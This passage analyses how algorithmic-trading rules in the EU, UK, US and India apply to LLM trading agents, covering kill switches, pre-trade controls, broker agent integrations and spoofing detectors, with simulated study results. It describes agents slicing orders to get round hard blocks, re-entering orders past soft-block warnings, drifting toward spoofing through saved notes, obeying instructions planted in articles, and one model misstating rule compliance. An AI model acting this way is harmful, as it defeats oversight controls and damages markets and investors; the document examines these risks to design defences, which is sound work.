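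Article 8 fits an LLM agent well because it caps the damage from behaviour that the tests missed, whatever the cause. Before deployment, firms must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of venues. A firm could start an agent with the shares of ten large companies, one venue and orders of no more than €1,000. The FCA found that firms generally deployed algorithms in slow phases, and that some began with small pilot trades under close scrutiny.

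### Annual assessment and stress tests: Articles 9 and 10

Every year a firm must assess its algorithms, governance and compliance with Article 17, and issue a validation report. The risk function writes the report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in the self-assessment, and national supervisors to look at how firms take account of AI in it. The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but some omitted whole topics, including IT outsourcing and compliance training. Both topics are central to an agent built on another company's model. A yearly cycle is also slow for such an agent, because the provider may replace the model several times between reports.

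Article 10 requires a firm to show in stress tests that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. An LLM agent sends comparatively few orders, so the venue connection is unlikely to be the bottleneck. The model service is more likely to fail, because many customers may call on it at once when markets fall. A single firm cannot simulate that demand in its own stress test.

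UK wholesale firms reported 170 operational incidents in 2025, and the FCA traced 26% of them to failures at third parties. RTS 6 requires a continuity plan that covers the loss of an external supplier. For an LLM agent, the firm's plan must specify who manages open orders and positions while the model is unavailable.

### When a change to the agent is material: Article 11

Under Article 11, a designated person must review any material change to the live trading environment before it happens. Article 5 requires testing before a substantial update, and a record of what the change was, when it took place, who made it and who approved it. ESMA defines a material change or substantial update as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm, system or strategy. Its examples include new decision rules, new markets, a different data feed and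 the retraining of a machine-learning component. The word "may" makes this definition very broad for a language model, since almost any change in the text the model receives could alter what it does.

A new version of the model is the clearest case, because retraining is on ESMA's list, even if the provider does it. But the firm may not find out about the change. Some services offer a general model name that points to whichever version is current, so the provider can switch versions overnight without anyone at the firm being able to review the change in advance.

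The firm can avoid this by specifying a dated version of the model and requiring the provider, by contract, to give notice before withdrawing it. The firm then has to finish testing the successor before the withdrawal or suspend the agent. It can also run the same few hundred test cases on the agent every morning and investigate if the answers change.

It is less clear when a prompt edit requires full testing. Changing the standing instructions from "buy only large companies" to "prefer undervalued small companies" introduces a new decision rule. But even correcting a spelling mistake can sometimes change how a model responds, so the firm may have to test an edit to learn whether it needs full testing. The firm could run a short automatic test after every edit, followed by full testing if the agent's behaviour changes by more than a set margin.

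Traders may also type instructions to the agent during the day. Conventional algorithms accept daily settings too, such as a maximum price, but the firm can test the permitted range beforehand. An instruction like "be more aggressive today" has no such range to test. A firm could restrict traders to fixed fields and choices, but the agent would then lose some of the flexibility that makes it attractive.

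The rules are hardest to apply when an agent's memory grows. Suppose an agent saves a note after each trade, and one note records that its sales fetched better prices while a large buy order was in the order book. More notes like this could lead it towards spoofing, even though its model and instructions have not changed since testing. Article 5 requires the firm to record the person who made a material change, but no person wrote these notes. The nearest guidance is ESMA's warning that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

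A firm could clear the agent's memory every evening, which returns the agent to its tested state but discards anything useful it has learned. It could also let the agent read notes without writing new ones, or regularly test a copy of the agent with its accumulated notes. The last option keeps the most of what the agent has usefully learned, but it is also the most expensive.

An agent may read hundreds of articles a day, and a firm that treated each one as a change to the algorithm could never trade. A workable approach would be to treat text that the agent uses for one decision and then discards as input, like a price, and text that remains to influence later decisions as part of the algorithm. RTS 6 does not make this distinction. The distinction would also not remove all risk, since an instruction hidden in a single article can cause harm before the agent discards it.

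The FCA found that most of the ten firms had a clear definition of a material change, though some had not documented theirs. Some firms checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, a practice that would also be useful for agents. Others required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. That is feasible for weekly code releases, but not when an agent rewrites its own notes every few minutes.

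### Stopping the agent and watching for manipulation: Articles 12 and 13

Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at every venue. This works regardless of how the agent chose the orders. But an agent that still has access to its tools may resend the cancelled orders, so the control has to be outside the agent and cut off its access at the same time. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so if the agent can start further agents, each needs its own identifier.

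RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. Stopping an LLM agent can leave a trade half finished, for example when it has bought shares but not yet sold the futures meant to offset the risk. With a conventional program, a trader can look up the next step in the code. The agent's plan may exist only in the text of its current session, so the firm should preserve that text when it shuts the agent down.

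Article 13 requires the firm to use automated surveillance to monitor all activity in its trading systems for signs of market manipulation. The surveillance system must be able to replay orders and trades, and to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The firm must review the system's settings at least once a year and adapt them when its trading strategy changes, which is difficult if the agent can change its strategy without any notification. Article 13 covers only manipulation, so the duty to look for insider dealing comes from MAR itself. The FCA found in its review that some firms had not invested enough in surveillance to keep up with their trading, and that some had only a few employees handling a very large number of alerts.

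### Why normal-sized abuse passes pre-trade controls: Article 15

Article 15 requires price collars, which block orders too far from a reference price, and maximum values and volumes for each order. It also limits the number of messages a firm may send to a venue. These controls do little against abuse, as the false order in the first section's spoofing example shows. That order was for 5,000 shares at €9.99, when the highest bid was €10.00. The limits below are illustrative.

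| Control | Limit | The false order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the highest bid | 0.1% below it | Passes |
| Maximum value | €100,000 | €49,950 | Passes |
| Maximum volume | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares | Passes |
| Message limit | 50 a second | One order and one cancellation | Passes |

An insider's purchase of 500 shares would pass just as easily. These orders are abusive because of the plan to cancel or the information behind the purchase, and neither appears in the price or the quantity. If the firm cut the maximum volume to 1,000 shares, it would block many honest orders, and the agent could still place five orders of 1,000 instead. ESMA says pre-trade controls are meant to prevent erroneous orders and system malfunctions that could disrupt the market. They do this as well for an LLM agent as for any other algorithm. If a model misreads a figure and tries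 to buy 5 million shares, the volume limit stops the order.

Another control in Article 15 counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. This could interrupt software that repeats a spoofing manoeuvre hundreds of times. But the count depends on a recognisable routine, and an LLM agent may vary its steps each time. A firm could instead count the agent's orders and cancellations across all strategies.

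ESMA treats hard blocks, which traders cannot override, as compulsory and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader as an order approaches a limit. To be effective, a soft block should require some action from the trader, such as re-entering the order. If the warning goes to an LLM agent, the agent can re-enter the order within seconds, which defeats the safeguard. Soft-block warnings therefore need to reach a person.

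If an agent learns that a hard block rejected its order for 12,000 shares as too large, it may send two orders for 6,000 simply to complete its task. ESMA says that traders must not be able to get round a hard block by slicing an order, and it expects firms to check the combined size of the slices against the original order. An agent may have no formal original order, so the check should cover all its recent orders in the same share.

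ESMA also tells firms to account for trading signals from generative AI and other non-deterministic technologies when they set these limits. It describes a setup in which the AI produces a signal and traditional trading software acts on it. That is a sound design for an LLM agent because the traditional software can enforce limits that no prompt can change.

### Monitoring while the agent trades: Article 16

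A firm must monitor its algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading during the hours it sends orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. ESMA reads Article 16 as requiring two lines of defence: the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function that can challenge that trader. Every agent covered by the rules must therefore have a human in charge of it.

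An LLM agent often takes several seconds or more to read its material and decide, whereas a high-frequency program can send thousands of orders in that time. This gives real-time monitors a better chance of stepping in before the damage grows, but they lack a clear expectation to compare the agent's trading with. The alerts are supposed to help staff identify "unanticipated trading activities", and a fixed strategy makes it fairly clear what to anticipate. For an agent, the firm has to set an expected range in advance, such as the shares it may hold, its usual number of orders and how often it cancels them. An agent can still misbehave within that range without real-time monitoring showing anything unusual.

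### The rules in the United Kingdom

The UK kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU, and it applies alongside provisions in the FCA's Handbook, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* explains. The FCA has been moving other inherited EU rules into the Handbook. Its *PS25/13* (October 2025) contains final rules transferring the related regulation on how investment firms organise themselves, and says that the substance stays the same. A later consultation proposes to transfer provisions of the UK's RTS 1 and RTS 7 and to revoke RTS 8. A&O Shearman's summary, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, does not list RTS 6 among the changes.

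British and EU firms therefore work from largely the same articles, but ESMA has no authority in the UK. Its view that an order still falls under the rules when a human clicks to send it may persuade the FCA but does not bind it. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI testing programmes. The examples apply to financial services generally, and a British firm deciding whether a longer memory or an edited prompt is a material change still has to work from RTS 6 and its own written definition.

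## Controlling the agents that customers connect to a broker

European rules on algorithmic trading do not cover private customers who use an agent to trade. These customers have no risk department, so any control beyond their own care has to come from the broker that takes their orders. US law requires brokers to check those orders but contains little about the software that produces them, whereas India requires the algorithm itself to be registered. The EU has a stricter regime for clients with direct access to a trading venue, but most private customers probably fall outside it.

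### How a customer's agent reaches the market

Most brokers that accept agents run a Model Context Protocol server. The customer adds the broker's connector to Claude, ChatGPT or another AI application, logs in on the broker's screen and authorises access, so the AI company never receives the password. When the agent calls the order tool, the server passes the order, or a draft of it, to the broker's order system. The broker then sends the order to an exchange or to a wholesale market maker, a firm that fills retail orders itself or passes them on.

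Some customers connect agents in ways that give the broker less control. The US brokers tastytrade and Webull supply server software that customers can run on their own computers. A customer can also let an agent operate the broker's ordinary website through a browser, and the broker might see only a normal login. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* warns that browser access gives the agent unlimited control of the account.

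*Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors had connected agents to live accounts by June 2026. None of them let an agent withdraw or transfer money, which makes theft harder but does little to prevent market abuse. An attacker could still profit by planting an instruction in an article that gets the agent to buy a share the attacker wants to sell.

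### Limits, approvals and liability terms

For *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, Inskip (2026) opened funded accounts at seven US brokers and connected them to Claude and ChatGPT where possible. The table shows the brokers' terms in early November, based on Inskip's comparison and the pages of Interactive Brokers and Robinhood.

| Broker | Who approves each order? | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
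| Interactive Brokers, default | The customer submits it | The agent can only draft orders |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Nobody | Cash in a separate partition; no margin, short selling or penny stocks |
| Robinhood, outside agents | Nobody, unless the customer turns approvals on | Separate account; no cap on order size |
| Webull | The customer, if the agent uses Webull's server; nobody, if it uses local software | Optional caps and list of permitted shares; local software starts with caps of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order |
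| Public | Nobody, once the customer has approved a standing strategy | No caps; separate account optional |
| tastytrade | Nobody, if the agent runs unattended | Default cap of $50,000 on an order's effect on buying power |
| Moomoo | The customer, if they choose to | Trades in the main account |
| TradeStation | The customer | The account's existing permissions |

Outside the United States, eToro offers agents a separate portfolio starting at $200. Robinhood has the most published figures on use. According to a Robinhood report cited by Finder, about 200,000 customers had opened agent accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, or roughly $8,000 per customer.

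Interactive Brokers sets the most demanding conditions for unattended trading. A customer must first approve and submit at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks, although the broker plans to offer a test as an alternative. The broker also slows the agent's orders. If the customer revokes the agent's access, orders already in the market can still trade until they expire at the end of the day, unless the customer cancels them. An investment firm under RTS 6, by contrast, must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately.

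At tastytrade, an agent must do a dry run of each order before placing it. The dry run produces a token that is valid for 60 seconds and only for that exact order, so the agent cannot preview the purchase of one share and then buy a thousand. But the same agent requests and uses the token, and the broker acknowledges in its documentation that the token is not human approval.

How well human approval works as a control depends on what the customer understands. In one of Inskip's tests, Claude drafted an options trade on an oil fund and chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because it offered "an extra week of time for the same cost". If the fund had reached Inskip's target price just before the earlier date, the later position would have been worth about $6.30 and the earlier one about $8.30. Inskip, who has 15 years' experience in brokerage and trading strategy, spotted the error, but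 many private customers would not have. A customer is even less likely to notice that an ordinary order for 500 shares is based on inside information in a forwarded email.

The brokers' terms put the risk on the customer. Interactive Brokers makes clients responsible for every order their account submits. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for their agents' orders, and Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". Such terms can determine whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but they cannot release the broker from its regulatory duties, which include checking and supervising orders. Section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or the rules made under it.

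### What US rules require of the broker

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Before then, some brokers let clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reproduces the rule, which defines market access mainly as the ability to trade on an exchange or alternative trading system as its member or subscriber. If a retail broker hands an order to another firm that sends it to the exchange, the second firm is the one with market access and must apply the rule's checks.

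Under the rule, the broker's automatic financial checks must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, falls outside set limits on price or size, or appears to duplicate another. The rule also requires regulatory checks, which the SEC lists in its Federal Register release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker must block orders in securities that the customer may not trade, restrict its systems to authorised persons, and ensure surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

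These checks apply to an agent's orders as they do to orders a customer types, but they do not cover the agent's instructions or reasoning. The rule blocks an order for a regulatory reason only if the relevant requirement applies before the order is entered, so a small spoofing order would pass, as it would under RTS 6.

The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". A cap in software on the customer's computer cannot replace the broker's own limit, because the customer may be able to change it. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff allow a broker to give control of specific regulatory checks only to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account, which excludes private customers and model providers.

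The staff also allow a broker to use outside technology if the broker keeps exclusive control and investigates the product instead of relying on the vendor's assurances. But in 2021 FINRA reported that some firms relied on vendors' financial controls without understanding how they worked.

FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, is broader but concerns the broker's own business. It covers the firm's associated persons, mainly its employees and representatives, and requires a supervisory system tailored to the firm's business, according to FINRA's *GenAI*. A customer's agent is not an associated person, so the broker need not test its prompts or approve its model. However, accepting orders from thousands of agents is now part of some brokers' business, so a supervisory system that ignored those orders would be hard to call tailored. The rule also requires procedures for a qualified supervisor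 to review the firm's securities transactions, which include customers' trades.

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09 of March 2015 gives guidance to firms that run algorithmic strategies themselves, covering risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. FINRA also requires a broker's staff to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy. This requirement does not apply to a customer who writes an agent's prompt or to the engineers who trained its model.

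The distinction is less clear when the broker supplies the agent. Robinhood chose the models for its in-app agents and built the tools they use, so it would struggle to argue that the agents are simply the customer's software. FINRA's rules apply when a firm uses generative AI in its business, which plausibly includes offering it to customers for trading. FINRA has not said how much of its 2015 guidance would apply in that case.

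### Direct electronic access in the European Union

Under direct electronic access, a client sends orders to a trading venue using the trading code of a member firm. Article 17(5) of MiFID II makes that firm, the provider, responsible for ensuring that these clients comply with the directive and the venue's rules. A client that is an investment firm also has its own duties, but for any other client, the provider alone is responsible for compliance, according to ESMA's briefing.

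Articles 19 to 23 of RTS 6 require the provider to pass every order through pre-trade controls that it sets and whose parameters only it may change. The provider must also monitor orders in real time, be able to stop each client's orders, and give clients and their traders separate identification codes. Before granting access, it must examine the client's strategies, systems, controls and disciplinary history, and it must review the client's controls at least once a year.

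This goes further than the US rule because the provider has to examine how the client trades as well as the orders. For a client with an LLM agent, the provider would have to ask what the agent is meant to do, who can stop it and how the client tested it. A retail broker could not do this by hand for 200,000 customers, but it could offer a few approved configurations and examine those.

An ordinary retail interface is unlikely to count as direct electronic access. Under Article 20 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a client has such access only if they can decide the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the venue, and how long it stays there within that timeframe. A customer whose order waits for the broker's server to process it does not have that control. This is especially clear at Interactive Brokers, which slows agents' orders. The answer could differ for a professional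 client with a fast connection, even at the same broker.

A broker that falls outside the regime may still have to comply with RTS 6. ESMA's briefing covers a chain in which another market participant's algorithm initiates an order and an investment firm executes it. In ESMA's view, the executing firm is then engaging in algorithmic trading, and if it is the only investment firm in the chain, it must comply with RTS 6. If this applied to private customers, the broker would be responsible for every agent it serves. But ESMA's examples involve two firms, or an algorithm from a company outside the EU, and the briefing does not say whether a private customer counts as a market participant.

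EU brokers may soon need to decide how to control the agents that customers connect. Interactive Brokers plans to offer Autonomous Trading to eligible clients of its Irish company, although its British company is not currently accepting new sign-ups.

### Registration and tagging in India

In India, SEBI's February 2025 circular requires an algorithm's orders to carry an identifier from the exchange. The broker acts as principal and the algorithm's provider as its agent. The broker alone handles customers' complaints, and it must monitor its interface for prohibited activity. If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a kill switch on all orders with that algorithm's identifier, regardless of which customers sent them.

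SEBI postponed the start twice while brokers and exchanges prepared their systems. Under its final timetable, brokers that missed the interim deadlines could not take on new retail customers for algorithmic trading from 5 January 2026, and the framework applied to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

Customers who write their own algorithms have lighter duties. Under the exchanges' standards, they need to register only if they send more than ten orders per second. Below that threshold, the broker marks their orders with a generic identifier. The threshold suits conventional programs, which become riskier as they get faster, but an LLM agent that takes several seconds over each decision would stay well below it even if its choices were highly unpredictable.

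How the rules treat an LLM agent therefore depends on who counts as its author. A company that sells a ready-made trading agent would need to register it. A customer who gives a general-purpose model a few sentences of instructions might count as the algorithm's developer, in which case only the generic tag would apply. SEBI also requires customers to connect from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved, which may be difficult when requests come from an AI company's shared servers. Interactive Brokers does not offer its AI integration in India.

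### A thousand customers with the same agent

Suppose a small company's shares trade at $10.00, and about 50,000 change hands on a normal day. The order book holds 25,000 shares for sale at prices up to $11.00. A thousand customers run the same agent with the same instruction, to buy shares in small companies on good news. An article reports that the company has won a large contract, and within a minute each customer's agent sends a market order for 100 shares, worth about $1,000. The orders total 100,000 shares, twice a normal day's volume. The first 250 orders buy everything on offer up to $11.00.

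| Check | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Webull's default caps | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order | Each order passes |
| Broker's price and size limits | One order at a time | Each order passes |
| Duplicate-order check | Repeated orders from one customer | No duplicates |
| Customer's credit threshold | Cash in one account | Each order passes |
| Broker's capital threshold | The broker's own total exposure | Probably passes, since customers pay in cash |
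| Exchange's price limits | The share's price, whoever is trading | Stops trades above $11.00 |

Only the last check, the exchange's price limit, is triggered. For a listed share of this kind, US exchanges block trades more than 10% away from the average price of the previous five minutes. If buyers remain stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The pause limits the damage but does not identify the cause, and when trading resumes the agents may treat the higher price as confirmation of the news.

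The variability of language models offers limited protection. Even if only 300 of the agents placed buy orders, those orders would total 30,000 shares, more than the book holds. Requiring customer approval would probably help more. Some customers would refuse, and the rest would approve at different times, which would spread the orders over hours.

A broker could see the pattern by adding up the orders from its customers' agents in each share and comparing the total with normal volume. The Market Access Rule allows for thresholds by security "where appropriate", but these thresholds concern credit and capital. The rule does not expressly require brokers to check how their customers' combined orders affect the price. Robinhood could build such a check fairly easily, because its agents trade only in dedicated accounts. At Moomoo, where agents use the main account, the broker would first have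 to separate their orders from the customer's own.

A check at one broker becomes weaker if the customers are spread across several. With 250 customers at each of four brokers, each firm would see demand for 25,000 shares, half a normal day's volume. FINRA can combine orders from different firms through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a national database, but usually not until the next day. FINRA's analysts would find a burst of small purchases that looked much like ordinary retail buying on good news, and would still have to discover that one agent was behind them.

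The model provider might see the connection sooner, because all thousand requests could run on its servers. Chmiel found Claude named in nine of the ten broker launches, and Roberts reports that Robinhood's in-app agents use models from only two companies. But a model provider does not see the order book and, unless it also acts as a broker, has no duty to watch for market abuse. House Democrats warned more generally in their June letter to the SEC that reliance on similar models could produce correlated trades, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

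India's system would work best here if a vendor had registered the agent. All thousand orders would then carry the same identifier, even if they came through different brokers, and the exchange could stop them together. If each customer had typed the same instruction into a general-purpose model, the orders might carry only the generic tag shared by every other slow algorithm.

The customers may have done nothing wrong. If the article was true and public, a thousand people were entitled to buy on it, and the price rose because of a crowded trade. But somebody may have invented the contract, bought the share beforehand and sold to the agents at $11.00. The agents' orders would be identical in both cases, so the evidence of manipulation would come from the earlier purchases and the source of the article.

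## Detecting manipulative orders placed by agents

Spoofing is easier to detect from orders alone than insider trading is, because the false order, its cancellation and the real trade all leave a record, while insider trading depends on what the trader knew.

### How a spoofing rule works

A typical rule compares the size of an order with the displayed depth, the quantity other traders show near the best price. It then measures how soon the account cancelled the order and checks whether the account traded on the opposite side of the book before cancelling. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) builds a rule of this kind into a market simulator published in November 2026. The thresholds below are the paper's experimental choices, and real firms set their own. The table applies them to the false order in the first section's spoofing example, assuming the trader cancels it after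 20 seconds.

| Condition | Threshold | The false order |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least three times the usual quantity at the best prices | 5,000 shares, against 500 at the highest bid |
| Distance from the best price | No more than three price steps | One step, €9.99 against €10.00 |
| Quantity filled before cancellation | Under 10% | None |
| Trade on the other side while the order was open | Any | Sale of 500 shares at €10.02 |
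| Time from entry to cancellation | No more than 180 seconds | 20 seconds |

The order meets all five conditions, so the rule raises an alert. Each condition is meant to exclude some innocent behaviour. An investor who enters a large order and then changes their mind has usually not traded in the opposite direction. A market maker trades in both directions all day, but many of its quotes are too small to meet the size condition. A separate rule adds up several orders from the same account to catch layering, and another flags self-matches.

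A firm has to match the time limit to how often an LLM agent acts. A high-frequency program may cancel an order within milliseconds, whereas the agents that Nandi and colleagues tested made one decision a minute. A five-second limit might suit fast software, but it would miss every order that such an agent cancelled at its next decision. A longer limit also brings in more coincidences, since an active account will often trade on the other side within three minutes for ordinary reasons.

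An alert shows that the orders fit the pattern of spoofing, but none of the conditions measures intent. Whether an unintended pattern is unlawful is a separate legal question.

### How learned detectors differ

A learned detector starts from examples that somebody has labelled as abusive or legitimate. Software computes a set of measurements for each example, called features, and finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Nandi and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, with seven features of an account's orders over a session. They include the share of displayed quantity that the account cancelled and the ratio of its order messages to its trades. The detector combines the features x₁ to x₇ into a score between 0 and 1:

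score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇))

The firm sets the score above which an alert appears. Several mildly unusual features can add up to an alert, whereas a rule produces none if the order misses even one condition. But an analyst who opens the alert finds a score and a list of weights, which are harder to check against the order book than a statement that the order was ten times the displayed depth. The weights are of little help if the model is a neural network.

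Labelled examples of manipulation are also hard to find. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) notes that many studies use synthetic or self-labelled cases because labels based on enforcement are scarce. It tests its own detector on dates from documented cases and treats all other days as unverified, since they may include manipulation that nobody caught. The shortage is worse for LLM trading agents, which have hardly any trading history to label. A detector trained on past cases therefore learns from the misconduct of human traders and conventional programs.

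### Why most alerts are false

Manipulation is rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a broker's customers generate 100,000 account-days, each being one account's trading on one day, and 10 of them are abusive. A detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. That 1% is about 1,000 account-days, so the analysts receive about 1,010 alerts, of which 10 are true. In general:

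share of alerts that are true = true alerts / (true alerts + false-alarm rate × innocent account-days)

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all 10, with 1% false alarms | 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches all 10, with 0.1% false alarms | 10 | About 100 | 9% |
| Catches 8, with 0.01% false alarms | 8 | About 10 | 44% |

If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alert, the first detector creates more than 250 hours of work. The third creates less than five hours but misses two abusive account-days, and a firm cannot easily defend a system it knows will miss a fifth of the abuse. Most firms choose a detector between the two and rely on analysts to close false alerts quickly, but analysts working quickly can also close a true alert by mistake.

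Trading agents could add to the false alerts that analysts must review. If a broker takes on 1,000 agent accounts and each account's ordinary trading triggers a rule on 5% of days, analysts get an average of 50 more alerts a day. But if the accounts run the same model with similar instructions, many of those alerts may have the same cause. One investigation could then explain dozens of them, provided the broker knows which accounts use which agent.

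### What two Claude models did in a simulated market

*TradeGauntlet* gives some idea of how often an agent with an honest task would set off such rules. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejected orders, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply or to act as a market maker while never holding a position of more than 30 lots.

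The instructions in some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. In some sessions, pre-trade controls checked every order. The basic control rejected very large orders, quotes at more than two price levels on one side, and orders that would trade against the account's own orders. The stricter control also capped the account's total open quantity on each side.

Both models triggered conduct alerts as market makers but not on the buying task, and every alert was for a self-match. The table shows the market-making sessions without controls and with the stricter control. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantity bought and the quantity sold, which is a fair measure of a market maker's useful work.

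| Model and instructions | Sessions with an alert, no control | Sessions with an alert, stricter control | Two-sided fills, no control | Two-sided fills, stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 lots | 18.1 lots |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 lots | 18.7 lots |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 lots | 14.0 lots |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 lots | 10.5 lots |

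For example, a self-match of this kind occurs when the agent has an offer to sell at €10.02, decides a minute later that the price will rise, and enters an order to buy at €10.03 without withdrawing the offer. The venue then matches the two orders. This looks more like carelessness than an arranged wash trade, but an analyst would still have to review every such match. With only 30 sessions, Sonnet's true rate could plausibly lie between about 17% and 53%, and the range is probably wider because several sessions used the same price path.

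The controls removed the alerts but also reduced trading. Across Sonnet's two sets of instructions, the stricter control reduced two-sided fills by about 15%. Most of that reduction probably had little to do with self-matches. Of the 89 orders that the control rejected, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have been self-matches and 9 exceeded the cap on total quantity. A firm that wanted only to prevent self-matches could use the self-match check alone and might keep most of the fills, although Nandi and colleagues did not test this.

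The one-sentence reminder in the prompt helped Sonnet but hindered Haiku, a model from the same provider. Sonnet had fewer alerts and no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, which reduced its fills by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit.

These results come from a simulation of one security on one venue, where the agents had no news to read and no other agents to deal with. About 7% of sessions were incomplete because the software could not parse a reply from the model. The experiment is better evidence about ordinary clumsy trading than about how an agent behaves under pressure to make money. In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues explicitly asked Sonnet to devise spoofing that would escape the rules. It refused in all 240 rounds, but other models, or Sonnet with a different prompt, might comply.

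### When zero alerts come from the control

A broker can report a year without alerts because its controls blocked its agents' misconduct, even if the agents kept attempting it. In *TradeGauntlet*, the controls alone guaranteed some of the zero alert counts. The pre-trade control rejected any order that would trade against one of the account's own orders, so there were no self-matches for the detector to find. Sonnet still attempted 16 such orders with the control in place.

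The same thing happens with limits on size. Suppose the usual quantity at the best prices is 1,000 shares. The control rejects any order that would take the account's open quantity on one side above 2,000 shares, while the rule for several orders raises an alert at 3,000. After the control admits the last order, fills and cancellations can only reduce the open quantity, so it never reaches 3,000. Nandi and colleagues prove that if the control caps the total at m times the usual quantity and the detector's threshold is k times that quantity, no alert of that type is possible when m is smaller than k.

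Preventing an abusive order is better than detecting it afterwards, so the control is still worth having. But the absence of alerts is then evidence only of how well the control works, not of how the agent behaves or how accurate the detector is. A supervisor who wants to know how an agent behaves should ask for the orders that the controls rejected, with the reason for each. A firm can also run the agent in a simulator with the controls switched off, as Nandi and colleagues did.

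Detectors can flag legitimate trading and miss manipulation. The learned detector falsely flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a simulated market maker that legitimately traded in large quantities, although its designers had set it to flag no more than 5% of the legitimate sessions used in training. It flagged none of the 400 sessions of four other legitimate programs. Rule-based detection flagged none of these 500 sessions, but it missed abusive patterns that were found by automated search and that the learned detector caught. The learned detector's training examples resembled those patterns, so catching them is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of manipulation.

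All 15 false alerts were for the kind of trader that replaces its quotes most often. If these market makers accounted for 1,000 of the 100,000 account-days in the earlier example, they alone would produce about 150 false alerts. A firm could set a higher threshold for known market makers, but it would then be watching its most active accounts less closely. An LLM agent that makes markets would present the same problem.

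### How well language models judge other traders' orders

Firms could ask a language model to do part of the analyst's work. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, tested whether models can follow trading rules and recognise breaches by others. The study appeared in August 2026 and later added results for newer models.

In the trading test, each model started with $100,000 in simulated cash and made three decisions a day for ten days. The rules varied by market. In one setting, based on Chinese shares, models could not trade at a price more than 10% away from the previous day's close or sell shares on the day they bought them. Ordinary software checked each order and rejected 8.9% of those from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Most of the rejected orders broke a trading rule, while some were rejected because the model lacked the cash or shares.

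Astra's figure is low partly because it submitted no orders in about 42% of sessions. Its rejection rate also rose to 14.6% with an aggressive trading persona, from 3.2% with a conservative one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, wrote that a share had risen by 15.4%, well beyond the 10% limit, then tried to sell at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. This suggests that an agent's ability to recite a rule is a poor guide to whether it will obey it.

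For the surveillance test, Luo and colleagues generated 900 trading records. Half belonged to a manipulative pattern such as spoofing, wash trading or a pump-and-dump scheme, in which traders push up a price and then sell. Each input to the monitor contained one marked record and up to four neighbouring records on each side. Precision is the share of the monitor's alerts that were correct, recall is the share of abusive records that it detected, and the F1 score combines the two.

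| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 overall | F1 for spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% | 75.9% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| Fixed rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 83.4% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 100.0% |

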